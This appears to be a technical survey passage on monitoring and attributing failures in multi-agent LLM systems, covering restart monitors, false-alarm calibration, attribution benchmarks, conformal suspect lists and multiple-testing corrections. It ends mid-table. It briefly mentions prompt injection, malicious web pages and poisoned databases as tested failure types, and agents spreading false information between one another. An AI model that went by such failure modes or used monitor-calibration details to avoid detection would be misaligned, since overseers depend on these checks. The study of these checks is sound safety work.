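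### Restarting the agents during a task

A comparison of two dates can come too late for a system that finishes its task in minutes. Barbi, Yoran and Geva (2025), in *Preventing Rogue Agents Improves Multi-Agent Collaboration*, monitored individual agents while they worked. In one of their games, one agent has a description of a culprit and must find the right person in a line-up that only a second agent can see. The first agent can end the game at any turn by accusing someone.

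Their monitors measure how uncertain an agent is when it names a suspect, using the probabilities its language model assigns to the possible next words. A simple classifier uses these measures and the number of turns played to estimate the game's chance of success. If the estimate falls below a threshold, the game restarts. Each of the two agents has its own monitor, which can force one or two restarts.

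Barbi and colleagues trained the classifiers on 210 games and used 90 others to choose the thresholds, which ranged from 0.36 to 0.55. They counted a monitor as right if it fired at any turn of a failed game, and as wrong if it fired in a successful game or did not fire in a failed one. This method balances false alarms against missed failures without capping the false alarm rate, which is reasonable when a false alarm adds only a few turns.

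On 180 test games with one restart allowed, the success rate rose by 6 to 11 percentage points, depending on the model. For Qwen-2.5-72B it rose from 59.8% to 70.1%, while the average game grew from 24 turns to 32. Restarting at random moments raised the success rate only to 62.5%, so most of the gain came from the monitors rather than the second attempt. In a second environment, where agents share a fishing ground, the fish stock survived in 55% of games, up from 35%, but this could be chance because there were 20 games and the margins of error were about 20 points.

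One result from Barbi and colleagues counts against the argument for naming an agent. When they reset only the agent whose monitor had fired, the success rate was 56.6%, slightly lower than with no intervention. The successful restarts also cleared the messages between the agents. False information was the most common problem they found behind the alarms, and it probably remained in the shared messages after the agent that wrote it was reset. Knowing which agent is faulty may therefore be enough to remove it, but not to repair the system.

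### Alarms with a chosen false-alarm rate

A monitor that can stop expensive work needs a stricter limit on false alarms. Dubey (2026), in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, sets one using only healthy runs. At each step, the monitor predicts what the agent will do next from its text, uncertainty and tool use, and adds the prediction errors to a running score, as in a CUSUM chart. Dubey records the highest score in each healthy validation run. To limit false alarms to 5%, Dubey sets the threshold at the score that only 5% of those runs exceeded.

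Because the threshold depends on the highest score in a whole run, it already allows for the many steps at which a false alarm could occur. To extend this to many agents, an operator could record the highest score that any agent reached in each healthy run of the whole system. This would also account for the links between agents. But the threshold would rise as agents were added, making small faults harder to detect.

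The false-alarm rate was hard to control in practice. On one set of tasks, Dubey's monitor caught 54% of failures but also flagged 11 of 63 healthy runs, or 17%. A monitor calibrated on one language model and used on another flagged 75% of healthy runs. Each deployment therefore needs its own healthy runs for calibration, and a system with several kinds of agent would presumably need a set for each kind.

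Simple fixed checks did better on the same runs. They recomputed the agent's stated total from the data its tools had returned and confirmed that it had made every tool call the task required. Together they caught 96% of failures and flagged none of the 63 healthy runs. Dubey then returned each flagged run to an earlier step and told the agent which check it had failed. This recovered 45% of the failed runs, compared with 16% for retrying alone, and raised task success from 52% to 73%. The gains came from the fixed checks, since the statistical monitor did not trigger the repairs.

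A check that never raised a false alarm would have no multiple-testing problem, but a clean record doesn't prove that a check's false-alarm rate is zero. Another of Dubey's checks, which looks for tool results in an impossible format, flagged none of 1,825 healthy runs. That result is still consistent with a false-alarm rate as high as about 0.16%, or 16 false flags among 10,000 healthy agents. Such checks also require a task with a verifiable answer.

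Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2025), in *E-valuator*, offer a formal guarantee for a single agent's run. Their method takes scores from any model that rates the agent's steps, and sets the alarm threshold from n runs known to have succeeded. To keep the false-alarm rate below α with probability 1 − δ, it needs

n ≥ log δ / log(1 − α).

With α and δ both at 5%, the method needs at least 59 successful runs. If 99 agents did the same kind of work and the operator divided α by 99, the minimum would be about 5,930. With fewer runs, the method sets the threshold at infinity and never raises an alarm. The smallest possible p-value in the permutation test creates the same obstacle, but successful runs are far harder to produce than permutations.

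Less strict monitors can still be worth using on a single agent. *Learn then Bet* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that learns readable rules from past runs, such as "the agent repeated an action and the tool failed", and stops a run when enough evidence has built up. On a set of software-repair tasks, it cut the text the model had to process by 34%, and the share of delivered results that were correct rose from 18.3% to 21.6%. It also stopped 13.6% of the runs that needed no intervention. At that rate, 99 healthy agents doing one run each would have 13 or 14 unnecessary stops.

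*AgentForesight* (2026) instead trains a single auditor to monitor a team of agents. After each step, the auditor reads the shared record and either lets the work continue or raises an alarm that identifies the responsible agent and the decisive step. It can therefore identify an agent without testing each one separately. But its training requires failed runs in which someone has already marked the decisive error.

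## The case for looking for the responsible agent only after an alarm or a failure

At most checks no agent is faulty, so any flag is false. An operator can avoid most of these false flags by monitoring one summary measure of the whole system and searching for a faulty agent only after that measure triggers an alarm or a task fails. If the operator uses a three-sigma chart and each search names one agent, a healthy system will have an agent wrongly named about once every 370 checks, regardless of the number of agents. Separate three-sigma charts for 10,000 agents would produce about 10,000 times as many false flags.

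The search also has better evidence, and it can find faults that a test for change misses, such as the planning agent's constant failure to query prices. After a failed purchase, the operator already knows that something went wrong and has a record of the figures each agent passed to the others. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026), a survey of multi-agent systems, defines attribution so that a method names an agent and a step only if an earlier evaluation has judged the run anomalous, and otherwise returns the empty set.

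### Alarm first, then explanation

*LumiMAS* describes a complete system of this kind. Its logging layer records every language model call and tool use, along with the time taken, the amount of text processed and what the agents wrote.

The detection layer tests the run as a whole. It uses autoencoders, neural networks that learn to compress their input and rebuild it. Because they train only on logs of healthy runs, they rebuild ordinary runs well and unusual ones badly. A run raises an alarm if its rebuilding error is large enough. One autoencoder works on performance figures such as duration and number of tool calls, another works on the agents' text, and a third combines the compressed versions of both.

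Two language-model agents read the log only after an alarm. A classification agent assigns the anomaly to a category, such as bias or a prompt injection (an instruction an attacker has hidden in the input). It can dismiss the alarm by choosing "benign". A root-cause agent then traces the anomaly to its source.

The main experiments covered seven kinds of failure, each with a test set of 200 runs, half of them faulty. On average, the combined detector caught 76.8% of the faulty runs and flagged 26.7% of the healthy ones. It did best with malicious web pages, catching 94% of the faulty runs and flagging 6% of the healthy ones. With a poisoned database, it was of no use because it flagged more of the healthy runs (65%) than of the faulty ones (61%).

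The same experiments compared the two levels of monitoring on the same runs. The baseline was a language model that judged each agent's inputs and outputs separately. Over the seven failures, it caught 81% of faulty runs but flagged 40% of healthy ones, and it took about eight seconds per run, compared with 0.06 seconds for the autoencoders. The system-level detector was right slightly more often overall (75% against 71%). But it had the advantage of training on healthy runs of each application, and the judge was far better at recognising bias and the poisoned database.

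A false-positive rate of 26.7% is more serious in operation than in a test where half the runs are faulty. Suppose one run in 100 is faulty. Among 1,000 runs, the detector would catch about eight of the ten faulty ones and flag about 264 healthy ones. The classification agent cut the false-positive rate by about 60%, which would leave about 106 false alarms. Even if it dismissed no real faults, about 13 of every 14 searches for a faulty agent would be in healthy runs.

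The threshold is part of the cause, because the developers chose it to balance precision and power on runs with the same even split. A stricter threshold would give fewer false alarms but miss more faults. This approach keeps false accusations low only if the system-level alarm rarely goes off in healthy runs, and LumiMAS's alarm does not meet that condition at its published settings.

### What the search adds to the alarm

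Wang, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Agent System Operations*, tried to measure how much each stage contributes. They ran 32 small office tasks three times each. In one kind of task, a program reads a refund policy and two order records and must update the right order. In 72 of the 96 runs, the experimenters altered one of the program's decisions, such as by making it select the wrong order. A run passed if the final state was correct and the program had done nothing unsafe along the way.

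| Help given to the program | Runs passed | Runs with no unsafe action |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.0% | 50.0% |
| Repair after the final result has failed | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Alarm during the run, then repair | 85.4% | 87.5% |
| Alarm, location of the faulty step, then repair | 87.5% | 87.5% |

Raising the alarm before the run ended brought the biggest gain. Repair after a failure corrected the final state in almost every run, but it could not undo a wrong update that had already left a permanent record. An operator who waits for tasks to fail therefore loses protection that an earlier alarm would provide, even if the later search for the responsible agent is perfect.

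With the alarm alone, 14 runs still failed. Locating the faulty step as well rescued two of them, a gain that was not statistically significant (p = 0.50). The experiment had little room to show a larger gain, because in the other 12 runs the program had already done something unsafe that no repair could reverse. Locating the step also shortened the average run from 12.5 tool steps to 11.2. The results suggest that localisation saved some work here, but its effect on reliability is unknown.

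The localiser found the exact step in all 72 faulty runs. But each run had only one planted error and a single program, which took about eight steps without intervention. The search becomes much harder with several agents and unplanted errors.

### Naming an agent from the record of a failure

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, May 2025) introduced Who&When, the first benchmark for that harder problem. It contains records of 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems. An algorithm assembled 126 of the systems, each for a single question, and each contributes one failure. The other 58 failures come from Magentic-One, a hand-designed system with five agents for tasks such as browsing the web and reading files.

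Each failure has a label for the responsible agent and for the decisive step. Zhang and colleagues define these through an imagined correction. For agent i acting at step t, let

Δ(i, t) = 1 if correcting that action would have turned the failure into a success, and 0 otherwise.

If several actions satisfy this, the benchmark takes the earliest. In the machine parts example, the search agent's misreading of the price would be the decisive error, even though the planning agent could have prevented the loss by asking about it.

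Three experts spent about 84 hours in total on the labels. They were unsure about 15–30% of their own annotations and discussed those until they agreed. The labels are careful human judgements about what would have happened, so a method that disagrees with one is not always wrong.

Zhang and colleagues tried three ways of having a language model read the record. In the all-at-once method, the model gets the whole record and names an agent and a step. In the step-by-step method, it reads one step at a time and stops at the first one it labels a mistake. In binary search, it predicts which half of the record contains the error, then repeats this on that half until one step remains.

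With GPT-4o, a leading model of the previous year, the all-at-once method was best at naming the agent, with 53.5% accuracy, but it found the step only 8.7% of the time, less often than random guessing (11.6%). The step-by-step method was best at finding the step, with 14.2% accuracy, but named the right agent only about 32% of the time. All these figures are averages over the two kinds of system, with and without the correct answer to the task.

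The methods did better when Zhang and colleagues tallied their results over many failures. In Magentic-One, all three methods most often identified the web-browsing agent, which was most often at fault. An operator could use such counts to decide which agent to improve first, without relying on any single result.

Even the counts may be biased. Xia, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Broke the System?*, found that the agents most often wrongly blamed are those that retrieve information or check the work near the end, because earlier mistakes first become visible there. These agents are also among those most often at fault, but in a system where they are not, the same bias could put the wrong agent at the top of the list.

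### How far attribution has improved

Newer methods have higher reported figures, but many are not comparable. Some judges are given the correct answer to the task and others are not, and some logs include what each agent was told while others contain only what it wrote. The table therefore pairs each newer method with the all-at-once method on the same failures and with the same information, so figures are comparable only within a row.

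| Failures and conditions | All at once: agent / step | Newer method: agent / step |
|---|---|---|
| Who&When, all 184, correct answer given, Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 66% / 28% | 70% / 46% (follows handoffs) |
| Who&When, algorithm-built systems only, no answer given, GPT-4o | 52% / 12% | 62% / 31% (trains on evaluators' votes) |
| TraceElephant, 220 failures, correct answer given | 62% / 28% | 67% / 33% (reruns suspect steps) |
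| LongRCA, 1,140 failures, no answer given, GLM-5.3-Flash | 38% / 1% | 52% / 24% (follows handoffs) |

*CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) reduces the number of suspects before the language model chooses one. It starts from the final result and works backwards through handoffs between agents, and through distinctive numbers, names and phrases that reappear in the record. The model can then choose only from the steps this search has reached.

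Limiting which steps the model could choose from risked excluding the real error, but it helped overall. When Luo and colleagues let the same model choose from every step of a run in LongRCA, where runs average 156 steps, its accuracy in finding the exact step fell from 23.6% to 20.7%. The restricted version also processed about a third less text.

Their reruns also give a rough idea of how much a better language model helps. In 2025, the all-at-once method, using GPT-4o and given the correct answers to the tasks, identified the right agent in about 55% of the Who&When failures and the right step in about 10%. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, the figures are 66% and 28%. Accuracy in finding the step has improved a lot, but even the best method in this comparison still identifies the wrong agent in three failures out of ten.

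The second row of the table covers AgentLocate, a method by Xia and colleagues. A language-model judge proposes which agent caused the failure and at which step. Three evaluators examine the proposal, and the method adds up their votes, weighted by each evaluator's confidence. It then trains the judge on the evaluators' comments and votes. The reported percentages are consistent with a test set of only 42 failures. If that is the size, AgentLocate named the right agent in 26 failures and the all-at-once method in 22, a difference that could easily be chance. The improvement in finding the step, from 5 failures to 13, is more convincing.

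The accuracy of a search after a failure depends on what the operator logged beforehand, and better records may help as much as better methods. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, built the TraceElephant benchmark from records that include each agent's instructions and everything it had been shown. When they kept only the agents' outputs, one method's accuracy fell from 66% to 54% in identifying the responsible agent and from 30% to 17% in identifying the responsible step. They estimate that even a developer could not reliably attribute at least 21% of the failures in Who&When, a benchmark that records only outputs.

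TraceElephant also defines the culprit differently, because its decisive step is the one at which failure became inevitable. If one agent invents a fact and a fact-checking agent lets it through, TraceElephant labels the checker as the culprit, whereas Who&When would normally label the agent that invented the fact. Two methods could therefore name different agents for the same run and both be marked correct, each on a different benchmark.

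### Rerunning the task and comparing the runs

A single record shows what happened but not what would have happened otherwise. In ordinary software, programmers partly get around this by running a faulty program many times and looking for the parts that are active when it fails and inactive when it succeeds, a technique called spectrum analysis.

FAMAS applies the technique to agents by repeatedly replaying a failed task. As Wang and colleagues describe it, the method breaks the record of each run into combinations of a situation, an action and the agent that took it. It scores each combination by how often it occurs in failed runs, how often it repeats within a run and how central it is to the run. The agent and action in the highest-scoring combination are the main suspects.

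Suppose the operator reruns the purchase of machine parts ten times, and five of the runs overpay. If the search agent misread a price in those five runs and no others, it is the obvious suspect. This method works only when the fault occurs in only some runs. If the supplier's page leads the search agent to make the same mistake every time, all ten runs overpay. The planning agent's switch to a worse supplier then also occurs in all ten, so frequency alone cannot show which of the two caused the overpayment. The reruns also need a copy of the environment, or the ordering agent will place ten real orders.

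Coincidence is a further problem when there are many actions to compare. Take an irrelevant action that occurs in each run with probability one half. It matches the pattern of five failures and five successes exactly with probability 1/2¹⁰, or about 0.1%. Among 1,000 independent actions of this kind, the chance that at least one matches perfectly is

1 − (1 − 1/1,024)^1,000 ≈ 0.62.

With 20 reruns it drops to about 0.1%. More reruns reduce false matches much as a stricter threshold does in a test, and both have drawbacks.

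### The highest score always names someone

The calculation about coincidences used no p-values, and most attribution methods do not produce any. They either score each candidate and report the highest, or ask a model to name the most likely one. The multiple-testing problem still applies, because the largest of many noisy scores is usually large even when no candidate is at fault.

If healthy agents' scores are independent and follow a standard normal distribution, the highest score is about 2.5 on average among 100 healthy agents and nearly 3.9 among 10,000. Either score would look suspicious on its own. A rule that always names the agent with the highest score is wrong every time in a healthy system, so its family-wise error rate is 100% in searches set off by a false alarm.

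When there really is a faulty agent, the rule becomes less reliable as the number of agents grows. If the fault raises that agent's score by three standard deviations, the agent has the highest score with the following probabilities:

| Agents in the system | Chance that the highest score belongs to the faulty agent |
|---|---|
| 10 | 90% |
| 100 | 68% |
| 10,000 | 21% |

With 10,000 agents, the rule therefore names an innocent agent in about four searches out of five. An agent-level monitor that flags every agent above three standard deviations has the same difficulty, but its long list of suspects makes the errors visible. The rule's answer looks much more certain because it names only one agent.

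Reading a record step by step also runs into the multiple-testing problem. If the model mistakes a sound step for an error 5% of the time, and the real error is at step 25, the chance that it reaches that step without stopping is 0.95²⁴, or about 29%. This may be one reason the step-by-step method did badly on long records in Who&When.

One remedy is to allow the method to name no agent. *VerifyMAS* (2026) instructs its model to list every agent for which there is reasonably strong evidence of fault, and to return an empty list if it cannot identify any with confidence. This removes the forced choice, but it does not control how often the model names an agent that is not at fault. To control that rate, the operator has to know how high the top agent's score usually gets in healthy runs and set the threshold above it, which amounts to a correction for multiple testing.

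The usual benchmarks cannot measure this error rate because they contain only failures. *CatchBench* (2026) reports that the evaluation for Who&When Pro, a later collection of 12,326 runs with planted errors, begins with a failed run and sets no limit on false alarms. A method could score 100% on such a benchmark and still flag an agent as faulty in every healthy run.

### A list of suspects with a chosen coverage

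If a method cannot reliably pick out the faulty step, it can return several steps and state how often such a list contains the faulty one. *Conformal Agent Error Attribution* (Feng, Sui and colleagues, May 2026) does this with conformal prediction, which turns any model's scores into sets that contain the right answer at a guaranteed rate. The paper adapts conformal prediction to return an unbroken stretch of a run, which is easier to inspect than scattered steps. The simplest version returns the opening part of the run.

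1. Collect n failed runs in which someone has already marked the decisive error.
2. Have a language model score each step for how likely it is to be that error.
3. In each marked run, add up the scores from the first step to the decisive one, and divide by the length of the run.
4. Sort the n results and take the k-th smallest as the threshold q, where k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
5. In a new failed run, add up the scores in the same way and keep the steps for as long as the total stays at or below q.

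With nine marked runs and a target of 80%, k is 8. Suppose the eighth smallest result is 0.30. A new run has ten steps, and the model scores the first six at 0.2, 0.6, 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.8. The total divided by ten is 0.29 after five steps and 0.37 after six, which is above 0.30, so the method returns the first five steps.

If the new run is exchangeable with the marked ones, meaning that it could equally well have been any of them, its own result is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the ranking. It is among the k smallest with probability k/(n + 1), and the list contains the decisive error exactly when it is. If there are no ties, this gives

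1 − α ≤ P(the list contains the decisive error) < 1 − α + 1/(n + 1).

The argument holds even if the language model performs poorly, although a worse model should produce longer lists. It requires at least 1/α − 1 marked failures, which is 4 for 80% coverage and 19 for 95%. The same minimum applies to the number of permutations in a single test.

In the tests, the lists achieved the promised coverage, but they were long. At 80% coverage on Who&When, even the best version kept 69% of the steps on average. The records from Magentic-One average about 52 steps, so a typical list at that rate would have 36 steps and would probably include most of the five agents. An operator would learn very little from it about which agent to repair.

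The method did better on synthetic failures, where Feng and colleagues planted the errors and could choose where most of them fell. When most errors were in the first third of the run, the opening-part version removed 59–71% of the steps. The quality of the language model hardly affected the length of the lists. A model that found the exact step no more often than chance gave lists about as short as those from a specially trained model that found it 73% of the time.

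This is probably because the method mostly learned where errors usually occur. If a model gave every step the same score, the procedure would keep the same opening fraction of every run, and that fraction can be small when most errors come early. The coverage would be exactly as promised, even though the procedure used no evidence from the run itself. A version that can return scattered steps did benefit from training, removing about 80% of the steps on the same data with the trained model and 21–24% with the untrained one. Who&When has too few labelled failures to train such a model, and the scattered version removed only 20% of the steps there.

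Feng and colleagues also used the lists to repair failures, by returning the system to the first step on the list and letting it try again. In three sets of 100 synthetic failures, 68–77% of these second attempts succeeded. Restarting from the single most suspicious step succeeded in 67–76%, and the differences were within the margin of error.

The guarantee is narrow in three ways. It holds only on average over failures like the marked ones, and the kinds of failure change when the operator installs a new model or repairs the most common fault. It is about the step the experts labeled as decisive, and their labels may be wrong. It limits how often the list omits that step, but not how many other steps or agents the list includes.

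The coverage guarantee also applies only to runs that have failed. If a false alarm leads the operator to apply the method to a healthy run, it will still return a stretch of steps, none of them faulty. A coverage of 80% therefore does not limit how often the operator blames an agent when there is no fault. Limiting this requires controlling the errors of the alarm and the search together.

Finally, the guarantee assumes that each failure has one decisive error. The retailer's case does not fit this assumption, because its two agents undermined each other while both met their targets. Reid and colleagues use the term diffuse causation for such cases, in which many individually reasonable actions combine to cause the harm and only the participating agents as a group can be held responsible. Tests of a method called DoVer have shown that, even in less extreme cases, several repairs can sometimes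 rescue the same run. Feng and colleagues suggest extending the guarantee to cover all the errors in a run, but that would require failures with every error marked, and Who&When marks only the earliest.

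## What the statistical corrections do and what they cost

Suppose a monitor has tested ten agents, A to J, and computed a p-value for each. An operator who flags every agent with a p-value of at most 0.05 flags six, A to F. Each healthy agent has a 5% chance of being flagged this way, and three standard rules reduce that chance by lowering the 0.05 limit.

| Agent | p-value | Bonferroni limit | Holm limit | Benjamini–Hochberg limit |
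|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.0050 | 0.005 |
| B | 0.004 | 0.005 | 0.0056 | 0.010 |
| C | 0.006 | 0.005 | 0.0063 | 0.015 |
| D | 0.021 | 0.005 | 0.0071 | 0.020 |
| E | 0.024 | 0.005 | 0.0083 | 0.025 |
| F | 0.041 | 0.005 | 0.0100 | 0.030 |
| G | 0.20 | 0.005 | 0.0125 | 0.035 |
| H | 0.38 | 0.005 | 0.0167 | 0.040 |
| I | 0.61 | 0.005 | 0.0250 | 0.045 |
| J | 0.87 | 0.005 | 0.0500 | 0.050 |

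The Bonferroni limit for ten agents is 0.05/10 = 0.005, so the correction flags only A and B. The chance of wrongly flagging at least one agent (the FWER) cannot exceed the sum of each healthy agent's chance of being flagged. That sum is at most 10 × 0.005, so the FWER stays at or below 5% no matter how the agents depend on each other.

Holm's procedure tests the p-values from smallest to largest and raises the limit at each step, from 0.05/10 to 0.05/9 and so on. It stops at the first agent whose p-value is above the limit, which here is D, and flags the agents before it, A, B and C. The FWER is again at most 5% under any dependence. Suppose, for example, that four of the ten agents are healthy. At most six faulty agents can come before the first healthy one, so the limit for that agent is at most 0.05/4. The chance that any of the four healthy p-values is that small is at most 4 × 0.05/4,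 or 5%. Holm's procedure flags every agent that Bonferroni flags and has the same guarantee, so there is little reason to prefer Bonferroni for a single check.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure gives the k-th agent on the list a limit of 0.05k/10. It finds the last agent within its limit, here E, and flags every agent up to that point, so it flags D even though D's p-value is above its own limit. The procedure keeps the FDR at or below 5%, which is a weaker guarantee than keeping the FWER at or below 5%.

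The Benjamini–Hochberg guarantee holds when the p-values are independent or have some kinds of positive dependence. *Sequential Tests of Multiple Hypotheses Controlling False Discovery and Nondiscovery Rates* (Bartroff and Song, 2013) describes the adjustment for allowing any dependence as a small logarithmic inflation. For ten agents, the operator divides the level by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/10, or about 2.9. On this list, the stricter version flags only A, fewer than Bonferroni, although Bonferroni gives the stronger guarantee. Holm may therefore be the better choice when agents influence each other in unknown ways and few of them are faulty.

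Another solution is to use e-values. An e-value is a nonnegative measure of evidence whose expected value is at most one for a healthy agent, so large values are rare unless something has changed. The e-BH procedure finds the largest r for which r of the N agents have e-values of at least N/(αr), and flags those agents. It limits the FDR to α however the agents' e-values depend on one another, without the extra divisor.

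### Wider limits for more agents

On control charts, a correction takes the form of wider limits. To keep the false-alarm rate of a system of 100 agents at 0.0027 per check, Bonferroni allows each agent 0.0027/100, or 0.000027. The limit k then has to satisfy

2(1 − Φ(k)) = 0.000027,

which gives k ≈ 4.2 instead of 3. The table shows what this does to the detection of one agent that shifts by three standard deviations.

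| Agents | Limit in standard deviations | Chance of an alarm at each check | Mean wait | Data needed to restore a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 50% | 2 checks | 1× |
| 100 | 4.2 | 12% | 9 checks | 2.0× |
| 10,000 | 5.1 | 1.6% | 62 checks | 2.9× |

The last column assumes that the noise comes only from random variation between an agent's answers, so that averaging twice as many answers halves the noise variance. Power falls steeply as agents are added, but the operator can restore it with a fairly modest increase in the number of answers from each agent. Going from one agent to 10,000 requires about three times as many answers per agent. This adds far less work than having to question 10,000 agents instead of one.

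The wider limits also depend more on the assumption that the data are normally distributed. With a baseline of only 20 observations, a limit set 4.2 estimated standard deviations from the mean gives each healthy agent a false-alarm rate of about 0.0006, more than 20 times the intended rate. About 6% of checks on 100 independent agents would then produce a false flag, instead of 0.27%. Limits that allowed for the short baseline would be about 5.6 estimated standard deviations from the mean, and they would have to be wider still if the data had heavier tails than the normal distribution.

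### Searching after a system-level alarm

An operator might try to avoid these drawbacks by testing single agents only after a system-level alarm. This works in a healthy system because no agent can be falsely flagged unless the system-level test has raised a false alarm, however lenient the later tests are.

Even when the alarm is correct, testing each agent afterwards can flag healthy ones. Suppose one of 100 agents has failed and the operator then tests every agent at the 5% level. The tests will flag about five of the 99 healthy agents, just as they would have without the alarm. The alarm is evidence that at least one agent is faulty, but it doesn't indicate which one.

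Closed testing fixes this by testing groups as well as single agents. For every possible group, the operator tests the hypothesis that all its members are healthy, and flags an agent only if the tests reject that hypothesis for every group containing the agent. Suppose the search, planning and ordering agents in the machine parts example have p-values of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.04. Uncorrected tests after an alarm would flag all three. A Bonferroni test for each group gives the following results.

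| Group | Smallest p-value | Limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.01 | 0.0167 | Rejected |
| Search and planning | 0.01 | 0.025 | Rejected |
| Search and ordering | 0.01 | 0.025 | Rejected |
| Planning and ordering | 0.03 | 0.025 | Not rejected |

Each agent's individual result is also significant at the 0.05 level, but the search agent is the only one for which the test rejects every group it belongs to, so the operator flags only that agent. The truly healthy agents form one of the groups, and a false flag is possible only if the test wrongly rejects that group. This happens at most 5% of the time, whatever the faulty agents are doing.

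A system of 100 agents has about 10³⁰ groups, but the operator does not have to test them all. Closed testing with Bonferroni tests always flags the same agents as Holm's procedure, which needs at most 100 comparisons.

Other group tests can provide information that Holm cannot. If the three agents had independent p-values of 0.06 each, Fisher's method, which combines p-values, would reject the group of three (p = 0.01) and all three pairs (p = 0.02), but no single agent. Since no pair is entirely healthy, the operator would know that at least two of the three agents had changed, but could not name any of them.

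When the agents already belong to teams, hierarchical testing is simpler. The operator tests the whole system first, and tests a smaller group only after rejecting the larger group that contains it. Each group gets a share of the 5% in proportion to its size. For 100 agents in ten teams of ten, the levels are 5% for the system, 0.5% for a team and 0.05% for an agent. Any false flag must start with the rejection of a healthy group that is not inside a larger healthy group. Such groups do not overlap, so their levels add up to at most 5%. Flagging a single agent still requires evidence at the Bonferroni level, but the operator may be able to identify a faulty team when the evidence against each agent is too weak to flag any of them.

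Bridgeford and Helm provide a suitable team test. It compares a whole group's positions on the map at two dates, and estimates the effect of chance by randomly swapping the two dates for each member. In most of their simulated settings, the test wrongly reported a change in unchanged groups about 5% of the time, as intended. It doesn't require recomputing the map for every shuffle. They applied it to the Republicans, the Democrats and all 99 agents, but did not use it to decide which agents to test next.

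Another option is to put new queries to the agents after the alarm. If the search applies Holm's procedure at 5% to these new answers alone, it wrongly flags an agent in at most 5% of searches, whether or not the alarm was right. With a system-level alarm rate of 0.0027, a healthy system would then have a false flag at most about once in 7,400 checks. The limit for the first agent would be 3.5 standard deviations instead of 4.2, which raises the chance of finding a three-sigma fault from 12% to about 31%. But the search starts only after an alarm, and a chart of the average of 100 agents would detect that fault at only 0.4% of checks, so the design helps only with faults that the system-level summary can show.

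### Why a false alarm is certain in the end

These guarantees cover one check, but a monitor may run for months. Dandapanthula and Ramdas prove that no correction can keep the error rates low indefinitely if the monitor has a finite average run length. They consider the worst-case error rate, which is the highest rate over all possible times of change and all stopping rules. A stopping rule decides when to act using only the data available so far.

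1. Suppose no agent ever changes. Every flag is then false.
2. Let T be the first check at which the monitor flags any agent. If the ARL, the expected value of T, is finite, T cannot be infinite with positive probability, so the monitor is certain to flag an agent eventually.
3. An operator who acts at the first flag acts at time T. The list at that moment has at least one agent on it, and all of them are healthy.
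4. The probability of at least one false flag is therefore one, and so is the false share of the list. The FWER and the FDR both equal one for this stopping rule, and neither can be higher.

A longer average wait before the first false alarm does not help, because even if that alarm takes 10,000 checks on average, the list at that point is still entirely false. Most operators would want to act at the first flag.

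A method can keep the FDR low at every fixed check and still have this problem. Gandy and Lau (2012), in *Non-Restarting CUSUM charts and Control of the False Discovery Rate*, run one CUSUM chart per stream. At each check they convert the height of every chart into a p-value, the chance that a healthy chart would be at least that high by then, and apply Benjamini–Hochberg to the p-values. Dandapanthula and Ramdas tried the method at the 5% level on 100 simulated streams that never changed. At checks 100, 200 and 400 the FDR was 5.1%, 5.4% and 4.7%, in line with the guarantee. But in 90.6% of runs the method flagged at least one stream during the 400 checks, so an operator who acted at the first flag would have had an FDR of 90.6%.

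Keeping the worst-case FDR below 5% indefinitely requires at least a 95% chance that a healthy system never raises an alarm. Halme and Koivunen point out that this is much stricter than the usual requirement on the ARL, and that methods that meet it use thresholds that rise over time. A fault that begins late therefore takes a long time to detect.

### Error over patience

Dandapanthula and Ramdas propose allowing the error to grow in proportion to the time spent monitoring. Their measure, error over patience (EOP), is the largest possible value of

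(error rate when the operator stops) / (expected number of checks before stopping),

over all stopping rules and all times of change. The error rate can be the FDR, the FWER or the PFER. If the EOP is at most α and the operator expects to monitor for at most B checks, the error rate is at most αB. An operator who plans 400 checks and accepts an FDR of 5% therefore sets α = 0.05/400 = 0.000125. The 5% then holds whenever the operator acts within the 400 checks, including at the first flag.

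A bound on the EOP for the FDR also keeps the ARL at or above 1/α, which here is 8,000 checks. With hourly checks, a healthy system would run for eleven months or more on average before its first false alarm. The bound on the FDR loosens as the average number of checks before stopping grows, and at 8,000 checks it reaches 100% and no longer limits the FDR.

The methods that meet this bound use e-detectors. An e-detector is a running measure of evidence for a change whose expected value, when nothing has changed, is at most the expected monitoring time. One version is the Shiryaev–Roberts statistic, which starts at zero and follows the rule

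M(t) = (M(t − 1) + 1) · L(t).

The factor L(t) is above one if the latest observation fits a change better than normal behaviour, and below one if it fits worse. If M starts at 0, factors of 1.5, 1.2 and 0.8 would take it to 1.5, then 3.0, then 3.2. For a healthy agent the factor is at most one on average, so the expected value of M grows by at most one per check. Adding one before each multiplication starts a new count of evidence at every check, so the evidence for a fault that begins late does not have to outweigh a long healthy record.

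With K agents, each with its own e-detector, Dandapanthula and Ramdas define two rules.

- e-d-Bonferroni flags every agent whose e-detector is at least K/β. The expected number of false flags when the operator stops is at most β times the expected number of checks. The same bound applies to the FWER.
- e-d-BH finds the largest r for which r agents have e-detectors of at least K/(αr), and flags those agents. The FDR when the operator stops is at most α times the expected number of checks.

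The second guarantee follows from the threshold. If e-d-BH flags R agents, each of them has M ≥ K/(αR), so 1/R ≤ αM/K. Each falsely flagged agent adds 1/R to the false share of the list, so the false share is at most α/K times the sum of the healthy agents' e-detectors. There are at most K healthy agents, and the expected value of each one's e-detector is at most the expected number of checks, so the expected false share is at most α times the expected number of checks.

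Dandapanthula and Ramdas also describe a version for operators who need the ordinary FDR guarantee with no time limit. It gives less weight to later starting points. In one example, evidence for a fault that begins at check ν has weight 1/(ν(ν + 1)), so a fault that begins later needs more evidence to be detected.

### One hundred agents over 400 checks

Dandapanthula and Ramdas test the rules on 100 independent streams with normally distributed noise, where a change shifts a stream's mean by half a standard deviation. With a horizon of 400 checks and an error budget of 0.05, the threshold for e-d-BH is

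K/(αr) = 100/(0.000125 · r) = 800,000/r.

After a shift of μ standard deviations, the logarithm of the evidence grows by an average of μ²/2 per check, which is 0.125 here. The number of checks needed to reach the threshold is roughly the logarithm of the threshold divided by 0.125.

| Situation | Threshold | Checks needed (first-order calculation) |
|---|---|---|
| One agent, monitored alone | 8,000 | 72 |
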